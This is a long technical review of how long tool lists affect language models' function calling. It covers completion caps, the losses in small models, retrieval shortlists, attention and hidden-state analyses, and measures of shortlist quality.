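The benchmark's grader recorded 849 failures across all tests as failures of "selection", but the model had made no call in any of them, and the cap had cut off 838. The label could easily mislead readers into thinking the models chose the wrong tool.

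To test whether the cap was the cause, Xu and colleagues reran the six configurations it cut off most often, with both the original cap and one 16 times larger. The table shows how each success rate changed, in percentage points, when the list grew from 8 to 128 functions.

| Configuration | Cap of 1,024 tokens | Cap of 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −62.8 | −2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | −61.8 | −2.8 |
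| Qwen3.7 Flash | −46.5 | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −35.1 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −29.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | −26.4 | −4.2 |
| All six | −43.7 | −2.7 |

The larger cap removed nearly all of the loss. The same six configurations had lost about 35 points on average in the main experiment, rather than 43.7, so the individual figures are noisy. But noise can't plausibly explain the 41-point difference between the two caps. The small remaining loss is probably also real, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 4.7 points.

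After a smaller increase, a developer might well have wrongly concluded that the cap was not the problem. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues raised the cap to 4,096 tokens for GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. With 128 functions, the cap still cut off 20 to 25 percent of the models' runs, and their combined loss shrank only from 23.6 to 21.3 points.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why a longer list makes a model reason for longer, though it tested irrelevant documents and chat history rather than functions. Models reasoned for longer, and less accurately, when the irrelevant material resembled the question, but not when there was just more of it. The distractors in Xu and colleagues' test closely resemble the correct functions, and a model that checks the labels of 128 near copies one by one will soon use up 1,024 tokens.

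### Losses that the cap doesn't explain

The cap never cut off eight of the 21 configurations, all of them recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their success rates changed little with the longer list, by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

However, that result comes from the harness that shortened the list after the first correct call. When the full list stayed visible, six of the eight models still lost no more than about 4 points, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost 16.7 and GPT-5.6 Terra lost 11.1. The cause of these two losses is uncertain because Xu and colleagues tested the larger cap only with the shortened list. The two models may have hit the cap later in the task, run into another limit or made worse choices.

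DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the clearest exception, because it does much worse with a long list for reasons other than running out of tokens in a response. It lost 18.1 points although the cap cut off only 0.7 percent of its runs with 128 functions, and it lost 20.8 points when the full list stayed visible. Two such similar losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The model was already weaker than most with 8 functions, at 69.4 percent. It was also the only one for which the harness requested high reasoning effort, although nothing shows that this caused the loss.

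On another benchmark, ToolSandbox, the effect was too small to detect. ToolSandbox tests agents in simulated environments where their calls change stored data, and it normally provides only the functions relevant to each scenario. Xu and colleagues ran 12 configurations on 32 of its scenarios. Adding ten distractors lowered the success rate by 0.5 points, and showing every function lowered it by 2.9. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from a 7.0-point drop to a 0.5-point gain, so the true effect could be nothing or a loss of several points. The increase in token use was much clearer, at about 17,000 tokens per task.

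### When only the catalogue grows

A system's catalogue can also grow while the visible list stays short. Xu and colleagues tested this with catalogues of 32, 512 and 2,048 functions, from which a retriever always selected 16 for the model to see.

One study compared two retrievers. The first, called flat retrieval, scored every function in the catalogue by the words it shared with the request. The second chose a connector, the service that a group of functions belongs to, and then ranked only that connector's functions. With 2,048 functions in the catalogue, flat retrieval put all the required functions on the shortlist for 19.4 percent of requests. Choosing the connector first raised this to 77.8 percent.

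Success rates dropped as retrieval missed more of the required functions. As the catalogue grew from 32 to 2,048 functions, the success rate fell by 79.6 points with flat retrieval and by 21.6 with the connector-first method. When both retrievers found the required functions, the connector-first shortlist gave better results for only one of the 21 configurations, so its advantage came from including the right functions more often, not from making the choice easier.

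The gap may be a different size in other systems. The catalogue was invented, and flat retrieval matched tools only by shared words. An embedding retriever might have done considerably better.

### What "long lists confuse models" can mean

Long lists caused the models of 2024 and early 2025 to name wrong functions, invent others and sometimes fail to make a call, even though the correct function was on the list. The evidence doesn't support such a general statement about the best current models. Most of those that Xu and colleagues tested could choose among 128 near-identical functions with little loss of accuracy, given enough room to reason and a clear rule for telling the functions apart.

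Their rule makes the task easier than many real ones, because a catalogue assembled from several MCP servers seldom includes instructions for choosing between two functions that both send an email. The list of 128 functions is also much shorter than the lists of 417 and 741 that caused the heaviest losses in Kate and colleagues' test, so the results can't show how current models would perform with several hundred.

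Shorter lists may still help strong models choose a little better. *TRACER* (2026) describes a method that uses the calls already made to shortlist likely next functions. Its tests measured whether models chose the right next function, given the correct calls up to that point. In the main test, showing GPT-5.4 only 5 of the 128 functions improved its accuracy by 4.7 points over the full list. Two other models also improved, while Grok-4 did about equally well either way. Some of the benefit may have come from the method's information about which functions usually follow one another, rather than from the shorter list. On a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list than with any of the method's shortlists.

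A developer whose agent does worse with a long list should therefore first check whether the failed runs contain a call. If they don't, and the responses end exactly at the completion cap, raising the cap may solve the problem without changing the list. A higher cap is less likely to be enough for small models. Xu and colleagues ran all 21 configurations on providers' servers, and the models with 8 billion parameters in the older experiments had trouble even finding and using what was in the prompt.

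## Why smaller models lose more

Small models usually lose far more accuracy than large ones when both get the same long tool list. *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training* (Caldeira, 2026) measured the difference with 443 functions pooled from BFCL's curated "multiple" items. Each model answered the same 200 requests twice, once with all 443 schemas in the prompt and once with ten that a retriever picked. The table gives name accuracy in percent.

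| Model | All 443 functions | Ten retrieved functions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5 | 84.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | 87.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 91.0 | 12.0 |

With ten functions, all four models scored within 8 points of one another, and the 8B and 70B Llamas differed by only two requests. With 443 functions, the best and worst models were 76.5 points apart. The small models could evidently call functions about as well as the large one, but not when the schemas took up 60,000 tokens. The 8B model scored 92 percent with a shortlist, while the 70B model scored 79 percent with the full list.

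The retriever did part of the small models' work by ruling out 433 functions before the models processed any input. Caldeira also reports that retrieval did little to improve the calls' arguments.

### No call, or a call to the wrong function

Given all 443 functions, the two small Llamas usually produced no valid call, while Qwen2.5 7B usually produced a valid call, but often to the wrong function. With ten functions, the Llamas' parse failures fell to zero.

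A missing call is harder to interpret than a wrong one because the software around the model can also cause it. BFCL's decoder once failed to detect any calls in a model's answers, although the model had written many. A completion cap can also cut off a response before the call, but that is unlikely here because these Llama models don't normally reason at length before they call a function.

The server's settings are a more serious possibility. Caldeira ran the models through llama.cpp, a program for running open models on local hardware. The user sets the size of the context window when starting the program. If a prompt doesn't fit, the server returns an error or drops part of the text, depending on the version. An error would have affected every request, because all the prompts contained the same schemas and differed only in a short question. The small Llamas got 5 and 12 requests right,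 so the server can't have rejected everything.

It is harder to rule out that the server dropped part of the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B handles 32,768 tokens by default and needs an extra setting for more. If the server had kept only that many tokens, the model would have received just over half of the functions, and its accuracy could hardly have exceeded 55 percent. Anyone who repeats the experiment should log how many prompt tokens the server processed.

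Two other results suggest that the small Llamas' collapse is real, even if the exact figures depend on the set-up. The 70B Llama handled the same long list in the same experiment. In a separate test by Kate and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 9 percent in its worst condition, and the weakest models often wrote calls that did not parse.

The prompt template, the fixed text around the schemas and the question, can also affect whether a model makes a call. Caldeira's templates worked with ten functions but might fail with 443, for example if the instructions on how to write a call end up tens of thousands of tokens away from where the model has to write it.

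Even without a long tool list, small changes in a prompt can greatly change how often a model calls a tool. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured this in tasks about graphs and molecules. Qwen3-8B called the tool in 81, 96 or 92 percent of the graph tasks, depending on which of three wordings was used for the tool's description. Moving the description into the system message changed the models' highest call rates by 24 to 51 points. Large models were also sensitive to wording. Qwen2.5 72B's call rate on the graph tasks varied by 99 points between wordings of the prompt, but it didn't vary once every wording ended with the same sentence.

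The call format also affects scores, and a single format can make a model look better or worse depending on the kind of task. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) compared two ways of prompting for calls. On BFCL's curated items that need several calls to one function, Gemma-3 4B scored 82.5 percent with the first format and 56.5 percent with the second. On items where it had to choose one function from several, it scored 85.0 percent with the first and 91.5 percent with the second.

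In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) dropped structured calls. Their models wrote the name of every available function with YES or NO beside it, and a parser read the list. Across ten models, the share of requests for which the model chose exactly the right set of functions rose from 69.1 to 87.5 percent. Structured output may therefore use up some of a model's ability to choose. But the new prompt also told the models to think first and made selection a separate step, so the format may not explain the whole gain. The tests had only seven or eight functions, none of which took arguments, and the open models were all large. Each answer also needs a line for every function, so a list of 443 functions would require 443 lines.

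Llama.cpp can restrict a model's output to valid function calls, which allows a fairly direct test of how the long list affected the small Llamas. If Llama 3.1 8B then named the right function for most requests, the list would have impaired only its ability to write a call. Valid calls to the wrong functions would mean that the list had also impaired its ability to choose between them.

### A list of 20 is long enough

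Small models can lose accuracy with lists much shorter than Caldeira's. Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on a version of BFCL padded to 20 functions per item. The table shows the percentage of curated "multiple" items that passed the syntax-tree check.

| Model | Each item's own list | 20 functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.0 | 49.0 | −35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.0 | 71.0 | −17.0 |
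| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.5 | 82.0 | −12.5 |

This comparison is the best evidence that size itself matters, because the three models belong to one family and probably had similar training. The 7B model appears to lose only 7.7 points in the overall scores, but its published score on the live items is lower than its category scores imply. Recalculating from the categories gives a loss of about 11.5 points.

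The 3B model's overall score fell from 59.9 percent with 10 functions in the list to 43.3 percent with 50. Fifty functions take up about 10,000 tokens, well within the model's context window.

A larger window does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested two 7B models with windows of a million tokens, first with only the correct functions in the prompt and then with 20 functions. The Qwen model fell from 82.0 to 71.2 percent, and the InternLM model from 58.0 to 16.3. The prompts fit easily in both windows, and the models were the same size, so something else must explain why InternLM lost almost four times as many points.

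Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Tool-DC, has the model look at several short lists instead of one long one. It works in three steps:

1. A keyword retriever finds the five most promising functions. The harness makes one group of those five, and five more groups that each combine one of them with a share of the remaining functions. The model tries to write a call for each group.
2. A program discards any call with an unknown function name, a missing or invented parameter, or a value of the wrong type.
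3. The model receives the schemas of the functions that passed and writes the final call.

With 20 functions, this raised Qwen2.5 3B's overall score from 53.5 to 64.8 percent without any training. The model evidently had some ability to choose that it couldn't apply to the whole list. Much of the benefit depended on the program, since the score dropped to 52.2 percent without the second step. The method also needs several model calls per request, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on single-step tasks.

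*AgentWeave* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks even more dramatic but is much weaker evidence. It tested Hammer2.1-1.5b, a small model trained for function calling, on 48 BFCL tasks with 16 functions each. The model completed no tasks when it saw all 16 functions, eight picked at random, or the eight whose descriptions were most similar to the request. It completed six when the AgentWeave program, which matches functions to the requirements in a request, chose the functions to show, an average of 4.8 per task.

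A difference of six to zero is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03), and an earlier pilot with 12 tasks gave two successes against none. But a list of only eight functions can hardly explain a score of zero. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is no larger and has no special training for function calling, passed 49 percent of Chen and colleagues' items with 20 functions. A fault in the prompt or the scoring seems more likely. None of the four conditions used each task's own short list, which would have shown whether the set-up worked.

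AgentWeave also removed more of the tasks' original functions, keeping all of them in 54 percent of tasks compared with 67 percent for the similarity method. Singla and colleagues suggest that the similarity method left in more functions that closely resembled the correct one, but they did not measure how similar the functions were.

### Memory, time and rounding on small devices

On a phone, a laptop or a small board, a long tool list causes trouble even if the model chooses well, because the list takes up memory. As the model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each token it writes. This store, the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

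Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token. That makes 65,536 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at the usual 16 bits each. Caldeira's 60,000 tokens of schemas would need 7.9 gigabytes, about twice as much as the model itself when stored at four bits per parameter. The ten retrieved schemas came to about 1,400 tokens, which need less than 0.2 gigabytes. For Llama 3.3 70B, the long list takes 19.7 gigabytes, which is only a little over half of the 35 gigabytes the four-bit model takes.

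The device also has to process the whole prompt before the model can generate a response. In Singla and colleagues' test, AgentWeave removed about 1,600 tokens per request and saved 28.5 seconds. If all the time saved came from prompt processing, the device processed about 56 tokens per second. At that speed, 60,000 tokens would take almost 18 minutes and 1,400 would take 25 seconds. A faster device would cut both times. Prompt caching avoids processing an unchanged list again, but the cache takes up memory.

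In *Less is More*, Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues (2025) measured time and power on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices. In their opening example, they gave a four-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B a single request to plot map data.

| Context window | Functions | Correct | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K tokens | 46 | No | 30 seconds | 27 watts |
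| 16K tokens | 19 | Yes | 20 seconds | 26 watts |
| 8K tokens | 19 | Yes | 17 seconds | 22 watts |

Energy use falls from 810 joules in the first row to 374 in the last. One request is weak evidence about accuracy, but the larger experiment used 230 requests from each of two benchmarks: BFCL, with 51 functions, and GeoEngine, which covers map and satellite tasks, with 46. Before receiving any schemas, the model described the functions it would need. The harness then used embeddings to match these descriptions to the closest real functions, or to groups of functions often used together.

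On BFCL, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's running time by 72 percent and its power use by 30 percent. The model picked the correct function for 93.8 percent of requests, but only 44.2 percent succeeded, mostly because its calls had other faults, such as inputs of the wrong type. Mistral 8B became faster but not more accurate. On GeoEngine, where each call depends on the previous one, Qwen2 1.5B and Phi-3 succeeded only about 10 percent of the time with the full list, so Paramanayakam and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

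Small devices also tend to run quantized models, whose parameters have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Rounding hurts the smallest models most. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that going from eight bits to four lowered Qwen2.5 32B's arithmetic score from 73.1 to 72.7 percent and the 0.5B version's from 21.3 to 12.8. Function calling shows a similar pattern. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, rounding lowered Gemma-3 1B's score from 23.9 to 8.7 percent, and that of a Qwen-3 4B model that reasoned before answering from 94.1 to 93.5. Either the Qwen model's larger size or its reasoning could explain the smaller drop.

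Paramanayakam and colleagues report much larger losses for Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded on 63.0 percent of BFCL requests at full precision, 44.4 percent at eight bits and 20.4 percent in the simplest four-bit format. Rounding is probably not the only cause. On GeoEngine, two of the three four-bit versions did better than the eight-bit one. The full-precision model also came from a different software library, which may have used a different template or settings.

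Rounding could widen the gap between a model's performance on short and long lists, but it can't by itself explain the gap, because the parameters are the same in both cases. Running Caldeira's test at both full and reduced precision would show how much rounding adds.

### Which description the model attends to

A model that picks the wrong function may have overlooked the right one, or taken it into account and still chosen another. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Shiyang Chen (2026), who was not involved in Tool-DC, tried to distinguish these cases by measuring attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. At each token, the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens in every layer, and a token with a higher weight contributes more to what the model computes next.

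The experiment used 300 live BFCL items with about five candidate functions each, and three models: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each item, Chen did the following:

1. Mark which tokens in the prompt belong to which function's description.
2. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, add up the attention weights on each description and average them over all the layers.
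3. Calculate how probable the model considers each candidate's name as the start of a call, and count the most probable name as its choice.
4. In the cases where that choice is wrong, check which description received the most attention.

The three models chose the wrong function in 198 of the 900 cases. In 80 percent of these failures, the correct function's description received the most attention, compared with 21 percent expected by chance. The wrongly chosen function received more attention than the correct one in only 10 percent of the failures. Chen concludes that the models usually find the right description but fail to turn it into the right choice, a final step Chen calls the readout.

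Chen then tried to repair the failures by changing the prompt alone and, separately, by directly altering the model's internal signals or output probabilities.

| Change | Failures repaired | Correct choices spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Put the correct function first in the list | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| List the correct function twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Raise the output probability of its name | 59.1% | 0.0% |
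| Increase attention to its description | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| Shift the internal state towards it | 90.9% | 1.9% |

These are averages over the three models. Chen's highest figure for prompt edits is 23 percent. The edits introduced about as many errors as they fixed, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the internal changes nearly supply the correct answer. The attention change adds 8 to the correct description's attention scores, which multiplies its weight relative to the rest of the prompt by about 3,000. A change that favours the right function so strongly would probably correct the mistake whatever its cause.

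In a more informative test, which didn't use the correct answer, Chen took the model's three most probable functions whenever it was unsure and chose the one with the most attention. Accuracy rose from 78.0 to 89.9 percent, so the attention weights contained useful information that the probabilities of the function names did not fully reflect.

However, most of the failures may come from the way Chen measured the choice. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the correct function about 93 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent when Chen compared name probabilities and 89.9 percent after the repair. When Chen gave the models the attention-based choice as a hint and let them write the call themselves, the share of fully correct calls rose by 1.8 points, which could be chance.

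The prompts were also very short, with a median of 228 tokens in a sample of 40, compared with 60,000 in Caldeira's experiment. Chen repeated the attention change on invented tasks with 12 and 20 functions. It still worked, but that test used the known answer again. With 443 descriptions, the weights might be spread so thinly that the correct function no longer stands out. Chen's measure always yields a function name, so it can't explain why the small Llamas wrote no call at all.

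### Reading the choice before the call

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes for a token as the token passes through its layers. They averaged the hidden states from two or three example requests for each function to get a "tool vector". The tool vector closest to a new request's hidden state predicts which function the request needs. Adding the difference between two tool vectors to the hidden state can switch the model's choice from one function to the other.

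With 15 functions in the list, this push made eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters write the chosen name for 56 to 78 percent of the function pairs. With 150 functions, the rate in the three models studied most closely fell from between 63 and 75 percent to between 20 and 25 percent. Most of the misses with 150 functions began with the right word but ended as another function's name, because the push affected only the first token. The drop therefore comes partly from this limit of the method and partly from the longer list.

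Part of the choice seems to form before the final layer. In the middle layers, the tool vectors changed more calls than an intervention that only raised the probability of the function's name. In the last layer, the simpler intervention worked at least as well.

Chen cites this work as evidence that the correct function can be read from the model's hidden state and that the error occurs in the final step. Wu and colleagues' results only partly support this. A separate text encoder, given the request but not the function list, identified the correct function about as well as the hidden state did. The hidden state may therefore reflect the topic of the request rather than the model's choice of function.

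To separate the two, Wu and colleagues shuffled the function list and looked at requests where the model's answer changed. In Gemma 3 4B, the hidden state matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times, so it tracked the model's own choice. In Qwen 3 4B, it matched each answer 76 times. In Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 92 and 80, which did not pass the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

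They also replaced the models' least certain BFCL calls with the function indicated by the hidden state. Accuracy fell for every model they tried, which suggests that the hidden state didn't contain a better answer than the call.

Other studies have found signs of tool-selection problems in models' hidden states, and these signs are about as easy to detect in small models as in large ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a conflict over which tool to select. The classifiers were right 86.0 percent of the time for Mistral-7B and 88.8 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, and worked best in the middle-to-late layers of both. According to Wu and colleagues, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) also found a signal for wrong tool choices, but did not test whether changing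 that signal would change the tool call.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) addresses the problem of missing calls more directly. It labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one, then trained a classifier to predict the label from the model's hidden state. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time across six models. The hidden state contained this information even in a model that could not express it in its output. The hidden state of a small model that stops making calls may therefore still indicate that it needs a function, though nobody has shown this with hundreds of schemas in the prompt.

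### Capacity, training or the final step

Small models may lack capacity, with too few layers and parameters to keep hundreds of descriptions apart. The three Qwen2.5 models fit this explanation, since each larger version lost less. But capacity can't be the only cause, because models of about the same size also differ greatly. With all 443 functions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 40 percent and Llama 3.1 8B scored 6 percent. The two 7B models with million-token windows lost 11 and 42 points.

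Training is a likely reason for those differences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that xlam-function-calling-60k, the public dataset they used to train models, puts few functions in each prompt. A model trained mainly on short lists may never have learned to search a long one, and Du and colleagues suspected that a similar training gap caused the losses they found from length alone. Training can also matter more than size in related tasks. Results got worse when Zhou and colleagues replaced their trained 8B planning model with the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, which had not been trained for that task, though planning the steps of a task is different from choosing among hundreds of schemas.

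An experiment could test whether small models lose more on long lists because they have less capacity or because they were trained on too few long lists. Researchers would take a small and a large model from one family and train two copies of each on the same requests, one with short lists and one with hundreds of functions. If training on long lists let the small model nearly catch up with the large one on such lists, lack of practice was the main problem, but if both improved and the gap remained, the main problem was capacity.

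A weak final step is the least certain of the three explanations. It may account for some wrong choices from short lists, but Chen's evidence depends heavily on how the experiment measured a choice, and Wu and colleagues' replacement test suggests otherwise. A good next test would be to measure attention while the model writes its calls freely with all 443 functions in the prompt. By chance, the correct description would receive the most attention in 0.2 percent of cases. If it still received the most attention in most failures, the model would be finding the right function but not choosing it, and better ways of reading out the choice might help. If it rarely did, the model would be failing to find the function, and a shorter list would be the more promising remedy.

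## Shortlists and how long they should be

Small models choose almost as well as large ones from a short list if the list includes the function they need. In Caldeira's test, the best model chose correctly for 92 percent of requests, so the ten retrieved functions must have included the correct one at least that often. A list of three would have been easier to choose from but would have left out the correct function more often.

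For a request that needs one function, the trade-off is between the two rates introduced earlier:

success in choosing = availability × selection

Suppose a developer lengthens a shortlist, and availability rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The added functions resemble the correct one, so selection falls from 0.95 to 0.80, and success drops from 0.76 to 0.72. A developer who tested only the retriever would record a 10-point improvement. Availability grows by a factor of 1.125, so the longer list would raise success only if selection stayed above 0.95 ÷ 1.125, or about 0.84.

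Selection accuracy can also fall as the shortlist grows, even if the model does no worse on the requests it already handled. A longer shortlist includes the correct function for more requests, but in these added requests the retriever ranked that function low, often because several others looked more suitable. The added requests may be hard for the model for the same reason.

### Keywords, embeddings and classifiers

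BM25 scores a function by the words its description shares with the request. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long descriptions get less credit because they match more words by chance. BM25 is fast and needs no trained model, but it fails when users and developers use different words. For example, in the MetaTool benchmark, a function called reflect_notes is the right answer to some questions about time dilation. Repantis and colleagues found that BM25 ranked the correct MetaTool function first for 33 percent of requests, compared with 60 percent for a small embedding model.

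Embeddings can match different words with similar meanings. The harness embeds each description in advance, so it only has to embed each new request. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a hit rate of 97.1 percent for a shortlist of three functions, chosen from 121 on five MCP servers. Each search took less than a tenth of a second.

Choosing from a larger and more ambiguous catalogue is much harder. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) used the 584 functions of a commercial office assistant. These functions belong to 110 services, such as Gmail, Outlook and Jira. The requests described a task without naming the function. The table shows how well GPT-5.4 chose with different shortlists. F1 combines precision (the share of chosen functions that were valid) with recall (the share of valid functions that the model chose).

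| What GPT-5.4 had to choose from | F1, percent |
|---|---|
| All 584 functions | 42.1 |
| 20 functions from BM25 | 32.8 |
| 20 from a small embedding model trained on tools | 48.7 |
| 20 from a large general embedding model | 52.5 |
| 20 including every valid function, the rest random | 68.8 |

The BM25 shortlist was worse than no shortlist. Functions for email, documents and projects share much of their vocabulary, so matching by words often left out the right functions, and the model could not choose a function that wasn't on the list.

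F1 understates the assistant's performance. As the catalogue grew from 51 to 584 functions, the number of valid functions per request doubled from an average of 1.6 to 3.2. A model that picks one valid function out of three gets low recall, although the user may need only one. A more practical measure is how often the model chose at least one valid function. GPT-5.4 did so for 69 percent of requests with the full list and 80 percent with the embedding shortlist.

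The size of the benefit also depends on the requests. The shortlist raised F1 by only 3.1 points on 731 requests whose functions were present at every catalogue size. On 1,435 human-labelled requests from real users, it raised F1 by 10 to 17 points for the three models tested. These models are not among the newest, but the results fit the earlier suspicion that real catalogues are harder than Xu and colleagues' 128 near copies.

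A trained classifier predicts which functions a request needs without comparing the request with their descriptions. *TinyAgent* (2024) describes a MacBook assistant with 16 functions for email, contacts, calendars and similar tasks. A small language model reads the request and outputs a probability for each function, and the harness keeps every function above 50 percent. The length of the shortlist therefore varies with the request, and averages 3.97 functions.

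The classifier was trained on 80,000 synthetic requests, each paired with a plan of the calls it needed. It can learn from these plans that a calendar invitation for two people usually needs get_email_address, even if the request doesn't mention email. The table compares the classifier with an embedding retriever and with no shortlist. A plan counts as a success if it has the right functions and the right dependencies between them.

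| Shortlist | Recall of required functions | Prompt, tokens | Success, 1.1B model | Success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 functions | 100% | 2,762 | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| Embeddings | 94.9% | 1,674 | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| Classifier | 99.8% | 1,397 | 80.1% | 85.0% |

The embedding retriever missed about one required function in 20, which was enough to make both models perform worse than they did with the full list. The classifier beat the full list by only 1 to 2 points on a test of about 1,000 requests, so its clearest benefit is halving the prompt. *TinyAgent* is inconsistent about whether the embedding retriever returned three functions or six, so the comparison between the two retrievers is less exact.

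GPT-4-Turbo wrote the test requests in the same way as the training requests, so the classifier would probably score below 99.8 percent on requests from real users. The classifier also has exactly 16 outputs, so adding a function means writing examples for it and training the classifier again, whereas an embedding retriever needs only the new function's description. The classifier therefore suits a fixed set of functions on one laptop much better than a catalogue that changes whenever a user connects another MCP server.

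### Why retrieval gets worse as the catalogue grows

A retriever ranks the whole catalogue, so each new function might outrank the correct one. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Static Tools* that this lowers accuracy for a retriever that returns only its best match. Let F(s) be the probability that a random incorrect function scores below s. If the correct function scores s in a catalogue of N functions, it beats all the others with probability F(s)^(N−1). This probability shrinks as N grows, unless no incorrect function can score as high as s.

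The table below assumes that the correct function outscores 99.9 percent of distractors. The second column is calculated from the formula, and the third extends the same calculation to a shortlist of five.

| Functions in the catalogue | Correct function ranked first | Correct function in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 3% |

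With 1,000 functions, about one distractor on average outranks the correct function, so a shortlist of five usually still includes the correct one. With 10,000 functions, about ten do. To keep availability constant, the shortlist would have to grow roughly in proportion to the catalogue.

The proof treats the distractors' scores as independent random draws, but real catalogues contain several functions for the same job. Lu and colleagues tested libraries of 100, 250 and 500 scientific functions that their system had written. When the system searched with the whole question, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on materials science fell from 35.8 percent with 100 functions to 27.4 percent with 250 and 24.0 percent with 500. It scored 30.1 percent with no functions, so the two larger libraries did more harm than good. The retriever returned three functions at a time whatever the size of the library, so longer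 prompts probably didn't cause the drop.

Lu and colleagues attribute the loss to crowding, in which functions that look alike but do different things push the correct one out of the top results. For example, two versions of a thermodynamic calculator might differ only in their assumptions. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often crowding happened, and performance did not always fall. On mathematics, GPT-3.5 improved from 54.8 to 59.8 percent as the library grew, perhaps because a larger library was more likely to contain something useful.

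Selection also gets worse in experiments with much larger catalogues. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a small Qwen model chose from web services in StableToolBench. Its F1 fell from 49.6 to 41.5 percent when the catalogue grew from 4,000 to 8,000 functions, and fell again at 16,000. Letting the model search over several turns raised the scores to 57.3 and 52.0 percent but didn't stop the decline. Repantis and colleagues report that Gan and Sun's *RAG-MCP* (2025) varied the number of tools from 1 to 11,100 and found clear degradation.

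*RAG-MCP* also proposed a retriever that, as *MCP-Zero* (2025) describes it, compares the request with the documentation of whole servers and gives the model every function from the best match. There are far fewer servers than functions, so the retriever chooses among fewer candidates. But if it picks the wrong server, the model gets none of the functions it needs, and if a request needs functions from two servers, the model can never get them all.

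Choosing the service first helped greatly in Xu and colleagues' test, where the alternative was matching words across the whole catalogue. Gillespie and Perry compared it with a good embedding model and found that it did worse. A language model that picked a service and then a function scored an F1 of 47.9 percent, against 52.5 percent for ranking all 584 functions directly, because the first step included the right service only 83 percent of the time.

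### Measuring a shortlist against chance

The bits-over-random measure corrects for the help that a long shortlist gets from luck. Its full formula also covers requests that several functions would suit:

bits = log₂(P_obs ÷ P_rand), where P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) ÷ C(N, K)

P_obs is the observed rate at which the shortlist includes at least one suitable function, and P_rand is the rate for a random list of the same length. N is the number of functions in the catalogue, K is the number shown, R is the number that are suitable, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If only one function is suitable, P_rand is K/N.

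For a catalogue of 500 functions and a retriever that never misses, the scores are:

- With 3 functions shown, log₂(500 ÷ 3) = 7.4 bits.
- With 100 functions shown, log₂(500 ÷ 100) = 2.3 bits.

Both shortlists always include the correct function. A random list of 100 functions is 33 times as likely to include it as a random list of three, a difference of about 5 bits.

*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling the length of a shortlist lowers the score by about 1 bit unless the success rate also rises. The success rate would have to double to offset the loss, which is impossible once it is above 50 percent. The score falls further when many functions would suit the request. If 15 of the 500 functions did, a random list of 100 would include at least one of them about 97 percent of the time, so even a perfect retriever would score almost zero.

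Repantis and colleagues count a shortlist as a success if it contains any one suitable function, so their scores don't show whether a list is complete when a request needs several.

### Two functions, five or fifty

Repantis and colleagues used the measure to train a program that sets how many functions to show for each request. The program goes down the retriever's ranking one function at a time, using the similarity scores so far to determine whether to stop. If the list includes the correct function, the reward is the number of bits that a perfect list of that length would score. Otherwise the reward is zero. The program therefore learns to stop early when the top results look reliable and to continue when they don't.

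On the 370 pooled BFCL functions, with BM25 as the retriever, this program showed an average of 7.4 functions per request and included the correct one for 90.3 percent of requests. Always showing 50 functions raised that only to 90.8 percent and added roughly 8,500 tokens per request, assuming each schema takes 200.

A fixed list of five functions sometimes did better than the program. On ToolBench, where the program chose from 50 candidates per request, the fixed list included the correct function 64.7 percent of the time. The program included it 61.9 percent of the time, with an average of 4.4 functions per list. It found 16.7 percent of the correct functions that the retriever had ranked sixth to twentieth, which the fixed list missed, but it stopped too early to include many of those ranked second to fifth. The gap was much larger on BFCL with an embedding retriever, where the program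 showed only 1.4 functions on average and included the correct one for 85.0 percent of requests, compared with 97.5 percent for the fixed list.

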